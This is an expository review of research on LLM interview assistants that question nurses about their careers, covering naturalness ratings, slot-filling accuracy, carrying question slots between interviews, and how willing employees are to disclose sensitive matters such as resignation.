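To measure naturalness, the researchers drew on relevance theory, an account of how people work out what others mean. In *Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber (2004) define the relevance of an utterance or other input by its positive cognitive effect and the effort needed to process it. A cognitive effect is a change in a person's picture of the world, and it is positive when the change is worth having, such as a true conclusion. Processing effort is the perception, memory and inference needed to produce that effect. Other things being equal, relevance rises with positive cognitive effect and falls with processing effort.

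Their example is Mary, who dislikes most meat, is allergic to chicken, and rings her host to ask what is for dinner. The host could truthfully say "We are serving meat", but "We are serving chicken" is more relevant because she learns more from it. He could also say "Either we are serving chicken or (7² − 3) is not 46". She would learn as much about dinner from this as from "We are serving chicken", but it is less relevant because she has to do the arithmetic first.

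The question "What start time would suit you from April?" is easy for Mori to answer after her remark about her mornings because it continues her own thought. The abrupt question about the wound-care course takes more effort to answer.

Hashimoto and colleagues wrote two questions on effort, about whether the assistant's questions often had unclear intentions and whether the topic often changed abruptly. Their other two questions were on cognitive effect, meaning how well the assistant drew information out of the nurse. Raters answered each question on a seven-point scale, with higher scores being better.

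The effort questions follow the theory fairly closely, although the theory defines relevance for a particular person and the raters were onlookers. The effect questions depart from it further. In the theory, an utterance has its effect in the mind of the hearer, here the nurse, but the raters judged how much information the assistant obtained from the nurse. Half of the naturalness score is therefore an impression of information yield. Wilson and Sperber also exclude false conclusions from the positive effects, but the raters' questions do not, so a leading question that draws a confident but false answer could look very effective.

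### How natural the conversations seemed

The raters were 88 workers on Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each read three conversations with the same persona, one for each version. The researchers first recruited 40 workers, calculated from the results that they needed about 90, then added 48 and analysed everyone together. Choosing the sample size from early results and then including those results in the final analysis can make a chance finding slightly more likely.

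The researchers compared the scores with two tests. Friedman's test ranks the three versions for each rater and checks whether the rankings differ more than expected by chance. Wilcoxon's signed-rank test then compares two versions at a time. Because this makes three comparisons per question, the researchers lowered the significance threshold for each comparison from 0.05 to 0.017.

| What the raters judged | Fixed slots | Generation | Abduction | All three versions, *p* | Abduction and fixed, *p* | Abduction and generation, *p* |
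|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear intentions | 4.90 | 4.94 | 5.23 | 0.071 | 0.058 | 0.040 |
| Few abrupt changes of topic | 4.45 | 4.33 | 5.06 | **0.008** | **0.003** | **<0.001** |
| Effective at extracting information | 4.65 | 4.58 | 5.01 | 0.087 | 0.080 | 0.010 |
| Second question on cognitive effect | 4.55 | 4.58 | 5.14 | **0.019** | **0.004** | **0.004** |

The abduction version has the highest average on every question, but the differences are significant (in bold) on only two, the one about abrupt changes and the second one about cognitive effect. The three versions do not differ significantly on clear intentions or on the first question about cognitive effect. On that first question, the p-value for abduction versus generation is below 0.017, but a pairwise result is weak evidence when the overall test finds no significant difference.

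Correcting for the four questions as well would lower the significance threshold for each overall test to 0.0125, and only the result on abrupt changes would remain significant. The advantage on that question was 0.6 of a point over the fixed-slot version and 0.7 over the generation version, while individual raters' scores typically varied by about 1.5 points.

The fixed-slot and generation versions did not differ significantly on any question (smallest *p* = 0.508). This counts against the researchers' argument that a fixed list makes a conversation unnatural, since new slots alone did not make it more natural.

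Each of the 88 workers rated one of 16 sets of three conversations, so each set had 5.5 raters on average. Their agreement shows that people preferred these particular abduction conversations, but with only 16 of them, another batch from the same system could score rather differently.

### Does more information cost naturalness?

The version that collected the most information also had the highest ratings for naturalness, including for clear intentions, while the version that collected the least was rated no more natural than the fixed list. These scores do not support Hashimoto and colleagues' conclusion that focusing on collecting information "led to a loss of naturalness in the dialogue", with some questions lacking a clear purpose.

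A trade-off could still exist within a version. The abduction conversations that collected the most information may have been the ones with the most puzzling questions, and the researchers may have noticed this while reading them. They could check this, because they have the items and ratings for every rated conversation, but they report no such comparison. It would have to use only the two effort questions, because the effect questions are about information, so their ratings would tend to rise with yield whether or not the conversation felt natural.

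The group's later role-play with human nurses gives stronger support for a trade-off. The fixed-slot version did best on both making its intentions clear and avoiding abrupt changes, which reverses the crowd workers' order. This may be because an onlooker with the whole transcript can see where a line of questioning is going, while the person in the conversation has to answer before finding out.

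Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, found that a chatbot's follow-up questions drew more detailed and informative open-ended answers from real respondents but made their experience slightly worse. They randomly assigned 1,800 people to an ordinary web survey or to one of two versions with a chatbot, which asked people either to confirm how it had classified an answer or to give a more detailed or relevant one. The chatbot could follow up only once per question. It ran on a version of GPT-3, which is even older than GPT-4o, and better-written follow-ups might annoy people less.

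Awkward questions can also lose information. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, had a voice assistant interview 15 university students about their use of AI. They told it to ask one question at a time, but 66 of its 230 turns with questions contained at least two, and the students often answered only the first. Similarly, in the generation version's interview with Takahashi, the assistant asks whether she can adjust her shifts and whether it can help with anything, and she answers only about the shifts.

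Whether information yield and naturalness trade off depends on what makes a conversation unnatural. An extra follow-up question obtains more information but tires people a little, whereas fixing a muddled question improves both yield and naturalness. The abduction version may have gained on both because it wandered less than the generation version.

### From the conversation to the report

Hashimoto and colleagues only counted the new slots, so there is no rate of hallucinated slots for any version. Yield and naturalness cannot stand in for that rate, because a hallucinated slot could raise both scores. For example, if the assistant asks a simulated day nurse which part of her night shifts she finds hardest, the simulator has to answer from its persona and may reply that its real complaint is the lack of promotion. That reply adds an item to the yield, and a rater may well find the exchange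 smooth.

The raters could have supplied a first estimate. They had to know the persona to judge whether the nurse kept to it, so the researchers needed to add only one question, about whether the assistant assumed anything about the nurse that neither her statements nor her persona supported.

The researchers did test slot filling, and those results are more directly relevant to this report. In their sample, the system recorded 103 values, of which 85 were correct, and it should have recorded 101. Its precision (the share of recorded values that were correct) was 82.5%, and its recall (the share of the values it should have recorded that it recorded correctly) was 84.2%. Given the sample size, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%.

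If the same error rate applied to a finished list of slots and the errors were independent, a list of eight values would be entirely correct only 21% of the time (0.825⁸ ≈ 0.21). A list of 16 values, about what ten turns produce, would be entirely correct less than 5% of the time and would contain nearly three errors on average. The real figures may be better or worse, because in later turns the model can correct a wrong value or replace a correct one with an error. A current model would probably make fewer errors, but a manager should not treat a report from this version of the system as a record of what the nurse said until the nurse has checked it.

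In the same counts, the system recorded 18 wrong values and missed 16 right ones. A wrong value recorded in place of a right one counts in both totals, so at most 16 of the 18 can be substitutions. At least two values therefore went into slots that should have stayed empty. The system may have invented these values or put the nurse's own words in the wrong slots. The slot error rate is between 18% and 34%, depending on the number of substitutions.

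The recall of slot filling also affects yield. The researchers counted an item as soon as the simulated nurse mentioned it and did not check whether it reached the report. If the abduction version brings out 90% of the items and slot filling records 84% of those, about 76% end up in the slots. The model's input for writing the report also includes the conversation, so the report may still contain some of the items that slot filling missed.

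Asking people to confirm what the assistant has understood does not reliably catch its mistakes. When the chatbot used by Barari and colleagues asked respondents to confirm how it had classified their answers, some agreed with incorrect classifications. A nurse going through a list of mostly correct statements after a shift may also confirm the incorrect ones.

### Putting a price on a question

Designers of dialogue systems have long needed a way to weigh what a conversation achieves against what it demands of the user. The classic method comes from AT&T in 1997, where Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a single score:

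performance = *α* · N(*κ*) − Σ *wᵢ* · N(*cᵢ*)

Here *κ* measures how accurately the system and the user exchanged the required information, corrected for chance agreement. Each *cᵢ* is a quantity to be minimized, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. N puts these measures on a common scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The evaluator collects users' satisfaction ratings and fits the weights *α* and *wᵢ* that best predict them.

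Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data on two telephone agents for train times. Agent A checks every detail with an explicit question and gets more details right (a mean *κ* of 0.83 against 0.66). But its calls average 50 utterances, including 27 repairs, while Agent B's average 28, including 10 repairs. Fitting the weights to the users' ratings gives 0.40 for success and 0.78 for repairs. With these weights, the less accurate Agent B scores 0.44 and Agent A −0.44, although the difference is only a trend (*p* < 0.07).

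The example shows that the method is appealing because its weights reflect what users mind, which a designer can only guess. But it is dangerous for staff interviews, because a nurse may be happiest with a short, pleasant interview that leaves out the one thing her manager needed to know, and she will not mark the assistant down for a mistake she never sees. Walker and colleagues also warn against carrying weights over from one task to another. Nobody could fit weights for the career interview yet, because the experiment had no real users whose satisfaction could be measured.

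*SparkMe* puts its balance of coverage, discovery and cost into a similar formula, the utility of an interview:

*U* = *αC* − *βL* + *γE*

where *C* is coverage of the topics planned in advance, *L* is the cost to the person interviewed, and *E* is coverage of emergent subtopics, which are relevant matters that the person raised and the topic guide did not contain. In this formula, the designers choose the weights. Every two turns, a planning module imagines several ways in which the conversation could continue, has a language model make up the person's answers, and estimates how much each path would add to the utility:

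Δ*U* = *α*Δ*C* − *β*Δ*L* + *γ*Δ*E*

This example applies the formula to Mori just after she says that mornings will be tight from April. For simplicity, the planner plans only one question ahead. Each question has a cost of 1, *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, and the expected gains are invented.

| Possible next question | Δ*C* | Δ*E* | Δ*U* when *γ* = 1 | Δ*U* when *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do you find the job at the moment? | 0.9 | 0.1 | **0.5** | 0.6 |
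| What start time would suit you from April? | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | **1.1** |

The assistant asks about the job, which is on the managers' list, when new matters count as much as planned ones (*γ* = 1), and follows up on the mornings when new matters count double (*γ* = 2). The choice changes at *γ* ≈ 1.17. The weight on cost, *β*, does not affect this choice because both questions have the same cost, but it determines when to stop. If *γ* = 1 and *β* is above 1, neither question is worth asking and the interview should end.

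A third possible question is "Which part of the night shifts will be hardest to manage?" Mori works days, but the language model that generates her answer may respond as if she worked nights and produce something rich and new. With Δ*C* = 0 and Δ*E* = 0.9, the question scores 0.4 when *γ* = 1 and 1.3 when *γ* = 2, which is higher than the other two questions. By definition, an emergent subtopic must come from the person, so the night shifts should add nothing to the score, but the planner has to score the question before she answers it. Raising the reward for discovery therefore also raises the reward for a plausible invention.

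Changing the three weights cannot remove this problem, because none of the terms measures whether a question has a basis. *SparkMe* allows for further terms or constraints, such as ethical ones. For hallucinated slots, a constraint is better than a penalty, because a guess that scores high enough on the other terms could outweigh any penalty. With a constraint, the program discards any question that assumes something found in neither the conversation nor the record, then compares the scores of the rest.

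In its own tests, with 200 simulated workers and a guide of 48 subtopics on AI at work, the system reached a coverage of 0.977 within 38 turns, while the best of four other AI interviewers reached 0.930. Its highest utility was 1.017, against 0.882 for the next best. The utility score favoured it somewhat, because one emergent subtopic counted as much as two planned ones and, by the automatic measure, none of the other systems covered any emergent ones. The system lost its lead in coverage when GPT-4.1-mini replaced Qwen3-30B as the underlying model. Three of the four other interviewers then covered slightly more of the guide (0.988 to 0.995, against 0.977), though the system still had the highest utility.

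As expected, when the planner gave no reward for emergent subtopics, the system found fewer of them in the simulated interviews and covered the guide in fewer turns. Adjusting the planner's weights changed the system's behaviour little unless one weight was much larger than the other.

In a further study, 70 real workers from seven professions each had an interview with either this system or MimiTalk, the strongest rival in the simulated test. On a five-point scale, they rated the new system higher for coverage (4.37 against 3.14), depth (4.06 against 3.09) and adapting to their answers (4.09 against 3.49). Ratings for clarity and comfort did not differ significantly, and comfort was almost identical (4.11 and 4.09). However, none of the workers was being interviewed on behalf of their own manager, and questions about AI tools are easier to answer than questions about resigning.

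Five experts in qualitative or human-centred research then compared 20 of the transcripts without knowing which system had produced them. They rated the new system higher for responding to what people said and for probing, but lower for letting people tell their story in their own terms (3.75 against 4.20). This last difference was not statistically significant, but with ten transcripts from each system, the comparison could detect only a large difference. Their written comments were consistent with the lower rating. The experts found MimiTalk's questions generally shorter and more neutral, while the new system sometimes asked long, many-part or heavily framed questions that could restrict what the person said.

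## Carrying questions over from one nurse to the next

In Hashimoto and colleagues' system, every interview starts again from the managers' eight slots. If one nurse raises a problem that the slots don't cover, the assistant has to discover it again with each of her colleagues. Hasegawa, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried keeping the new slots for the next nurse in *A Dialogue System for Semi-Structured Interviews by LLMs*. Human interviewers often work this way, starting with a few basic questions and adding to them as they meet more people.

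The researchers adapted the 16 personas from the earlier test so that each has an entry for the same ten attributes, such as "past career", "family and home" and "memories and episodes". The assistant starts with slots for two of these attributes, the nurse's current career and her concerns, and has to find the other eight.

### Ten modules

The system consists of ten modules, each a separate call to GPT-4o with its own prompt.

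| Module | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Make small talk, as the interviewer and as the simulated nurse |
| 3 | Decide when the small talk has reached a career topic |
| 4 | Fill slots from the nurse's answers |
| 5 | Predict persona attributes |
| 6 | Create a slot from the conversation |
| 7 | Create a slot from a randomly drawn topic |
| 8 | Choose an empty slot and write a question |
| 9 | Answer as the simulated nurse |
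| 10 | Decide whether to end the interview |

Module 5 has the most influence on what the assistant asks. It groups the filled slots under broader headings, so "leadership experience" and "workplace atmosphere" might both come under "career/workplace". Hasegawa and colleagues call these headings predicted persona attributes. A label on each heading shows whether the assistant has already asked about it in this interview. The module leaves out any subject the nurse answered with "I don't know", so the headings become a list of subjects nurses have had something to say about.

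The program then chooses at random, with equal probability, between two ways of adding a slot. Module 6 creates a slot from the conversation. Module 7 uses a topic drawn at random from a pool of 50, regardless of what the nurse has been talking about, and the program removes that topic from the pool.

Hasegawa and colleagues write that module 6 creates slots related to the predicted attributes, but the prompt they print requires a topic that "cannot be classified under any" of those attributes. If they used that prompt, module 6 also steered the interview away from subjects that had already proved useful.

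Module 8 chooses the next question, giving priority to empty slots for a predicted attribute the assistant has not yet asked about. It has to word the question broadly. For a slot about attitudes to learning at work, the prompt recommends "Could you tell me about your experience at work?" Such a question is unlikely to lead the nurse, though she may not see its purpose. Interviews last between 17 and 20 turns, so module 10 cannot end one early even if the assistant has nothing useful left to ask.

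When the next nurse arrives, the program keeps the slot names and predicted attributes, erases the previous nurse's answers and resets the labels to "not asked". It also erases a note that it should keep. When a nurse says "I don't know", module 4 writes a note in the slot against creating similar ones. The program stores this note as the slot's value, so it erases the note along with the answers and keeps no record in the slot that the previous nurse didn't know the answer. The program keeps a count of how often it has used each slot, but the prompt for choosing questions has no instruction to consult it.

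### From four attributes to ten

Hasegawa and colleagues ran the system on four of the simulated nurses in turn. They compared it with a baseline that reset to the two initial slots and the full pool of topics before each interview. The first author read the conversations and slot lists and counted the attributes collected.

| Interview | Baseline: attributes (of 10) | Baseline: slots | Slots carried over: attributes (of 10) | Slots carried over: slots |
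|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 16 | 4 | 18 |
| Second | 4 | 18 | 6 | 31 |
| Third | 5 | 17 | 8 | 41 |
| Fourth | 4 | 18 | 10 | 52 |

Much of the large improvement follows from how the researchers set up the pool. The 50 topics included all eight attributes that the assistant had to find. Since the program never put a topic back, it was bound to draw all eight eventually, and Hasegawa and colleagues say that they removed topics for this reason. The baseline started each interview with a full pool, so it could find the attributes only by chance.

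A rough calculation shows how much the pool alone could explain. If every new slot were a blind draw from it, the expected number of attributes on the list would be

2 + 8 × (new slots ÷ 50)

With slots carried over, this gives 4.6, 6.6, 8.2 and 10 for the four interviews, very close to the 4, 6, 8 and 10 that the researchers counted. For the baseline it gives between 4.2 and 4.6, and the actual average was 4.25. The assumption overstates how many new slots came from the pool, because module 6 also created some, including "Workplace relationships". If only half the new slots came from the pool, the expected figure for the fourth interview would be 6, and module 6 would have to account for the rest. Hasegawa and colleagues do not report which module created which slot.

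A listed attribute is useful only if the assistant asks about it, and the system chose its questions well. Only 13 of the final 52 slots matched a persona attribute, but 13 of the 16 slot-based questions in the fourth interview came from those slots. Choosing at random from the final list would have produced about four such questions. Prioritising subjects that had worked before is probably the most valuable part of the design.

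The experiment still barely tests whether the system can discover anything. If the researchers had given the assistant the ten headings at the start, it could have asked about all ten in the first interview. The case for carrying slots over is that nurses will raise matters nobody anticipated, and testing this would require attributes outside the pool. One run of four interviews is also very little evidence, since a different order of draws could have changed the result.

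### What the fourth nurse was asked

The other 39 slots matched none of the ten attributes. They include stock investment, horse riding, favourite mascot character, favourite snacks and the world 100 years from now. Nearly all are ill-fitting, and some could also be intrusive. A nurse may well object if her employer's assistant asks about "love and relationships" or "primary care doctor".

Most of these probably came from a pool of general topics. In an earlier Japanese-language paper, *状態遷移モデルおよび大規模言語モデルを用いた半構造化インタビューのモデル化* (2025), the same researchers analysed conversations with all 16 personas and found eight main topics and 20 subtopics. All of them concerned work or its effect on family life, so the model could evidently keep an interview going without bringing up horse riding.

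In the printed conversation with the fourth nurse, who works in obstetrics and gynaecology, the assistant asks unnatural questions because it uses ill-fitting slots. After she explains that she is in her eighth year as a nurse and has moved from a regional hospital to a university hospital, the assistant asks about her routine after waking up. Later, after she describes herself as sincere and hard-working, it asks, "Have you ever been interested in stock investments or asset management?"

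Counting the opening small talk, the assistant asks 17 questions and receives five replies of "I don't know". Three concern her morning routine, investments and foreign travel, which come from ill-fitting slots. The other two come from slots that suit a career interview:

- The assistant asks whether she is doing anything to improve her professional skills. She says she doesn't know, although she has already said twice that she wants to qualify as a midwife.
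- For the slot "memories and episodes", it asks about a failure and how she overcame it. The persona printed with the prompts appears to be the same nurse, and her memory is of a patient thanking her after childbirth. A more open question might have brought it out.

The second of these also affects the headline result. Hasegawa and colleagues count ten attributes for this interview, but the nurse gives information on only nine, because one attribute has a slot and a question but no answer.

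The assistant also repeats itself. Its last question is about hobbies, and she answers with the same sentence about cafés and films that she used in the small talk.

### Why "I don't know" makes the system look better

The simulated nurse has to say "I don't know" whenever a question goes beyond her persona. This is a sensible way to stop the simulator from making things up, but it also means that a bad question has almost no consequences. The reply takes a moment, and the nurse answers the next question just as fully. The simulator is also instructed not to ask questions, so it cannot reply "Why do you need to know that?"

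When a question seems unrelated to her career, a tired nurse at the end of a shift has to work out why it was asked and decide how much to say. By the fifth such question, she may be giving short answers to the good ones too. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) covers interviews with real participants, some of whom complained of generic or repetitive questions and some of whom reported tiredness or distrust.

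The burden of a long interview can be easy to miss even with real people. *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned people to a telephone survey of 46 or 123 questions with the same AI interviewer. Ratings at the end of the call were similar, but when a human interviewer rang several days later, people who had taken the short survey were more positive. This is weak evidence about a career interview of 17 questions, because only 24 people took part in the follow-up and even the short survey was much longer. But it suggests that a rating collected by the assistant itself may not reveal how tiresome the interview was.

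A more serious problem is that real nurses do know what they do after waking up, and many would answer out of politeness. Module 4 would record the answer, and module 5 could then make "morning routine" a predicted attribute, which would give it priority with the next nurse. The system can recognise an irrelevant subject only by the reply "I don't know". The simulator gives that reply to subjects the researchers left out of the persona, so the assistant receives a signal of irrelevance that real nurses would not provide.

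A follow-up experiment gives this some support. *LLMを用いたペルソナ情報収集インタビューにおける人間・疑似対象者間の比較* (Hasegawa, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated interviewees with people who played prepared personas of IT engineers, shop staff and teachers. In the first round of nine interviews with each group, the researchers identified 99 attributes in the people's conversations and 59 in the simulated ones. The gap was smaller in the second round. One person playing an engineer gave usable answers about social media and controlling emotions, which are also among the 39 unmatched slots in the nurse experiment.

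The same experiment shows that predicting attributes is harder with people, who give vaguer answers and often say several things at once. The F score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.86 for engineers, 0.75 for shop staff and 0.86 for teachers when the interviewees were people, compared with 0.97, 0.87 and 0.96 when they were simulated. Most of the errors with people were omissions. If the system overlooks something a nurse has already told it, it may ask her again.

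Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the scores with people to between 0.94 and 0.96. However, the same people had already done the interview once, so practice may explain part of the gain.

### A score with no charge for bad questions

The number of attributes collected measures coverage of a fixed list. An assistant that asks ten good questions scores 10, and so does one that also asks seven more about snacks and mascots. In the utility formula in *SparkMe*, this score corresponds to coverage alone, with no weight on the interviewee's effort. Asking about an important matter outside the ten attributes doesn't raise the score either.

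In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a fuller set of measures. They rate each answer from 0 to 2 for relevance to the research questions, multiply the rating by the length of the answer and add up the results, so a long answer about shares would score nothing in a career interview. Interviews also have a time limit, and the simulation estimates how long each answer would take to say, so an irrelevant question leaves less time for better ones. The researchers separately count leading and unclear questions, and measure how comfortable the participants felt.

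Their simulated participants are also more useful for exposing stray questions. Each has 200 memories, 194 of them unrelated to the planned topic, so they can give a real answer to a question about mornings. Across 12 measures, five AI interviewers' scores in simulation correlated with their scores in studies of 450 people at 0.86 on average. None of these studies was about nurses' careers, but the result shows that a simulation can be informative if its designers check it against people.

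### What could happen on a real ward

Hasegawa and colleagues have not tested the system on nurses who work together, and they leave the problems of long-term slot accumulation to future work. The risks below are therefore inferences from the design.

The first is that one bad slot could affect everybody's interviews. Suppose the model wrongly creates "strain from night shifts" during Mori's interview. In the earlier system, only Mori would be asked about it. If the slot carries over, the assistant could ask the next 20 nurses the same question. Some of them do work nights and will find something to say, especially if the wording assumes a problem. Their answers would make the subject a priority for later interviews, and the manager might eventually read ten reports that mention night shifts. She could reasonably conclude that there is a problem across the ward, even though all ten mentions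 result from one mistaken guess. Carrying slots over makes the reports less independent of one another, so agreement between them is weaker evidence.

Shared memory has caused similar errors in other systems. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that store information from one user and reuse it with others. In one example, a user querying a hospital database explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the assistant later applies that definition, without saying so, to another user who means the calendar year. Such carry-over affected 57% to 71% of test runs. The researchers had chosen instructions that would cause errors if reused, so these figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. Cleaning the information before storing it cut the rate from 57% to 6% in a workplace chat system, but only from 71% to 33% with one of the hospital databases.

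The second risk is to confidentiality. The program erases each nurse's answers, but a slot's name can reveal what she said. If one nurse complains about the deputy leader, the model might create a slot named "relationship with the deputy leader", and the assistant might ask her colleague about it the next morning. On a small ward, the colleague may guess who complained. Sociologists say that internal confidentiality is kept when people in the same setting cannot identify one another from what the researcher reveals. *Ethical challenges in qualitative sociology*, a review of the literature, lists hospitals among the places where researchers have found it hard to maintain.

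Human interviewers face the same difficulty. *A reflection on ethical and methodological challenges of using separate interviews* (Gumede, Ngwenya and colleagues, 2019) describes interviewing adolescents and their older carers separately in rural South Africa. It warns that a direct question to one person may unintentionally disclose what the other has said, which limits how far an interviewer can probe. An interviewer who knows both people can at least notice the danger and hold back, but the career-interview prompts contain no instruction to do so.

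Abstract slot names, which the prompt for module 6 requires, would reduce this risk. "Workplace relationships" reveals much less than "relationship with the deputy leader". But the more abstract the names are, the more they resemble the headings managers already use, and the less useful it is to carry them over.

A hospital could instead keep only some slots. In *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys*, Velez (2024) also turns people's answers into questions for later respondents, but filters out repetitive and offensive ones first. Respondents then rate the questions, and the program shows the highly rated ones more often. Each person gets the same number of questions however large the collection grows. Ratings would soon get rid of the mascots. They could also bury a serious problem that affects only two nurses, though Velez guarantees every question a small chance of appearing.

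For career interviews, it might be safer to add a new slot only after several nurses have raised the topic unprompted and a manager has then approved the wording. Answers to the assistant's own questions about the topic should not count, or a bad slot could qualify just because the assistant asked about it often enough.

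## Asking nurses about resignation and other sensitive matters

A career interview is most useful when it tells the manager something new, but a nurse often has a good reason for not having mentioned it. Resignation is the clearest case. A manager who learns early that a nurse may leave can offer a transfer, change the rota or start recruiting. But the same manager may decide who gets a training place or a recommendation for promotion, and may prefer someone who is likely to stay. Nurses take similar risks when they talk about poor health, trouble at home or a difficult colleague.

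A nurse who has decided to leave can tick "resignation" on the hospital's questionnaire. The preliminary interview is more valuable for a nurse who ticks "continue" but has doubts, and she has the most to lose by being frank.

### Disclosure to a computer

Hashimoto and colleagues hope that nurses will be franker with the assistant because of an experiment that Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California published in 2014. *It's Only a Computer*, a conference report on this research by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, describes how they recruited 239 people to talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. The interviewer asked easy questions first, then questions about symptoms such as poor sleep, and finally more cheerful ones.

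The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer, and told the others that a person in the next room was watching and choosing the questions. In both groups, a person operated the interviewer in some sessions and a computer operated it in the rest. The researchers analyzed data from 154 people, after excluding participants who did not believe what they had been told and sessions in which the operator had found out what the participant believed.

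People who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged (16.54 against 18.61, *p* = 0.03) and made less effort to present themselves well (56.29 against 59.76, *p* = 0.05). Neither score depended on who actually operated the interviewer. The effect was modest. The printed effect size for fear is 0.75 standard deviations, but the value calculated from the paper's means and standard errors is a little under 0.4.

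These scores come from questionnaires about how people felt, and Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of how much people disclosed. The larger problem for career interviews is that the experiment removed only the person listening at the time, whereas a nurse's manager reads the report later. Delay may still help. The researchers cite an earlier survey technique in which people answered more honestly when they sealed their answers in an envelope, even though they knew someone would eventually read them. But that reader was presumably a stranger with no say over their promotion.

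A closer comparison comes from the US military, where service members returning from a deployment complete a health form that goes into their military record. Many fear they will lose a posting or a security clearance if they admit to symptoms of post-traumatic stress. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) asked 24 members of the Colorado National Guard about the same three symptoms in three ways. The Guard members reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on an anonymous version and 0.79 to an animated interviewer.

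The interviewer had some advantages, because it asked more open questions and always came after the anonymous form. A second study used identical wording for both. Its 126 serving and former service members reported 1.21 symptoms to the interviewer and 1.05 on the form, a difference that was no longer significant (*p* = 0.08). The difference remained clear only among people with milder symptoms.

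In the first study, the researchers had also promised that nobody outside their team would receive the recordings. A career-interview assistant is friendly but reports to the employer, and neither study tested that combination. One result suggests that the employer matters a good deal. In the second study, veterans reported an average of 1.27 symptoms and active-duty personnel only 0.16, even though their answers were anonymous. Lucas and colleagues think the active-duty personnel were unwilling to report symptoms. The veterans may also have had more symptoms, and the active-duty group appears to have been small.

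Research outside the military gives mixed results:

- Yokotani, Takagi and Wakashima (2018), in *Advantages of Virtual Agents over Clinical Psychologists during Comprehensive Mental Health Interviews*, had 55 Japanese students talk to both an on-screen agent and a clinical psychologist. The students disclosed more symptoms to the psychologist overall, but more sex-related ones to the agent. The psychologist's interview was longer and also covered past symptoms, which probably raised the total.
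- Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 146 studies of 23 kinds of response. They found no significant difference in self-disclosure, with strong statistical support for there being none.
- Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports the reverse of the 2014 result. People shared more when they believed that the chatbot was a person.
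- Leybzon and colleagues found that most people in their small follow-up survey were at least as comfortable discussing sensitive topics with an AI interviewer as with a human one.

A computer probably helps most when people would be embarrassed to tell a person. A nurse who conceals a plan to resign is more likely to be worried about the consequences, which are the same whether a person or a computer asks. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) reports that people using an AI system for health advice told it about their anxiety and bereavement. It attributes this to the lack of social consequences and to users' freedom to decide what to do with the information. Nurses can answer a career interview without social consequences only if they really have that freedom.

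People who are more willing to talk do not necessarily give fuller answers. Zhang and colleagues used a voice assistant to interview 15 students. Five felt more comfortable or more willing to share, but some felt less need to go into detail. Several brought up job interviews without being asked, and one said an AI interview would suggest that the company "didn't have time to sit down". A nurse who is thinking of leaving because she feels ignored could easily conclude the same about her employer.

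### Four depths of question

Hashimoto doubts that a warmer tone alone will get nurses to open up, because anonymity, power and what the system remembers also affect what people say. He therefore plans to study the order of the questions, which he sorts into four levels of depth. The examples here are invented.

| Level | What the question concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Facts that are easy to confirm | How long have you worked on this ward? |
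| 2 | Values and satisfaction | Which part of the work do you like best? |
| 3 | The future she wants and how far the present falls short | How close is this job to the one you want? |
| 4 | Core emotions and intention to leave | Have you thought about working somewhere else? |

Suppose that Sato, an invented colleague of Mori's, has worked on the surgical ward for eight years and has started looking at jobs in hospices. If the assistant opens with the level 4 question, nothing she has said explains why it is asking. She may wonder whether someone saw her reading job advertisements, or whether the hospital is drawing up a list. The safe answer is "no", which the assistant records. The slot is now full, so nothing prompts the assistant to return to the subject.

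Now suppose the assistant starts with the facts. Sato says she has been on the ward for eight years and is happiest when she has time to sit with dying patients. She would like to do palliative care full time, but the hospital has no unit for it. If the assistant then asks, "Have you thought about working somewhere else?", the question follows from what she has said. She can mention the hospices as part of her career plans without seeming to confess to disloyalty.

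*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) provides some evidence for starting with easy questions. Participants talked to a chatbot on two days, once about hobbies and tastes and once about loneliness and lost relationships. The chatbot introduced itself either as a companion that would remember them or as a stranger that would not. When loneliness came first, people felt more comfortable with the stranger. When hobbies came first, this difference disappeared and people enjoyed talking to the companion more. Some found the companion intrusive unless the easier conversation had built up some rapport.

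A career-interview assistant is more like the companion, because it keeps what the nurse says for a report. But the easy conversation in this experiment lasted a whole session and covered a harmless subject, so a few factual questions at the start of an interview may have less effect than that session did.

Hashimoto plans to look for good sequences in Japanese counselling dialogues and a collection of emotional-support conversations. These conversations should show how to approach a painful subject gently. They are less reliable for predicting what an employee will tell her employer, because a counsellor does not normally report to the client's manager.

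Good ordering also puts some pressure on the nurse. After everything Sato has said, a flat "no" would sound odd, so she may answer a question she would rather avoid. The assistant could warn her that the next question is about leaving and that she can skip it. Yoshida and Yoshino's hidden steering, which relies on surprisal (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model), would instead keep her from deciding in advance how much to say.

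### The question tree

An assistant that follows the nurse's interests may never reach level 4. Nagasawa and colleagues had this problem with an earlier interviewer that continued or changed the topic according to the person's attitude. People disclosed more, but the conversation drifted towards what they wanted to talk about. *Question-Guiding Strategy Based on Question Tree for Adaptive Interviews*, by Nagasawa, Hashimoto and Shiramatsu, proposes a way to keep adapting to the person while moving towards the information the system needs.

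The questions are arranged in a tree. A question's children are follow-ups for more detail on the same topic, and its siblings are questions on other topics. If the assistant has just asked Mori about the wound-care course, a child might be "What would you most like to learn on it?" and a sibling might be "How are your shifts working out?" The program moves to a child when the person seems willing to continue and to a sibling when it is time to change the topic.

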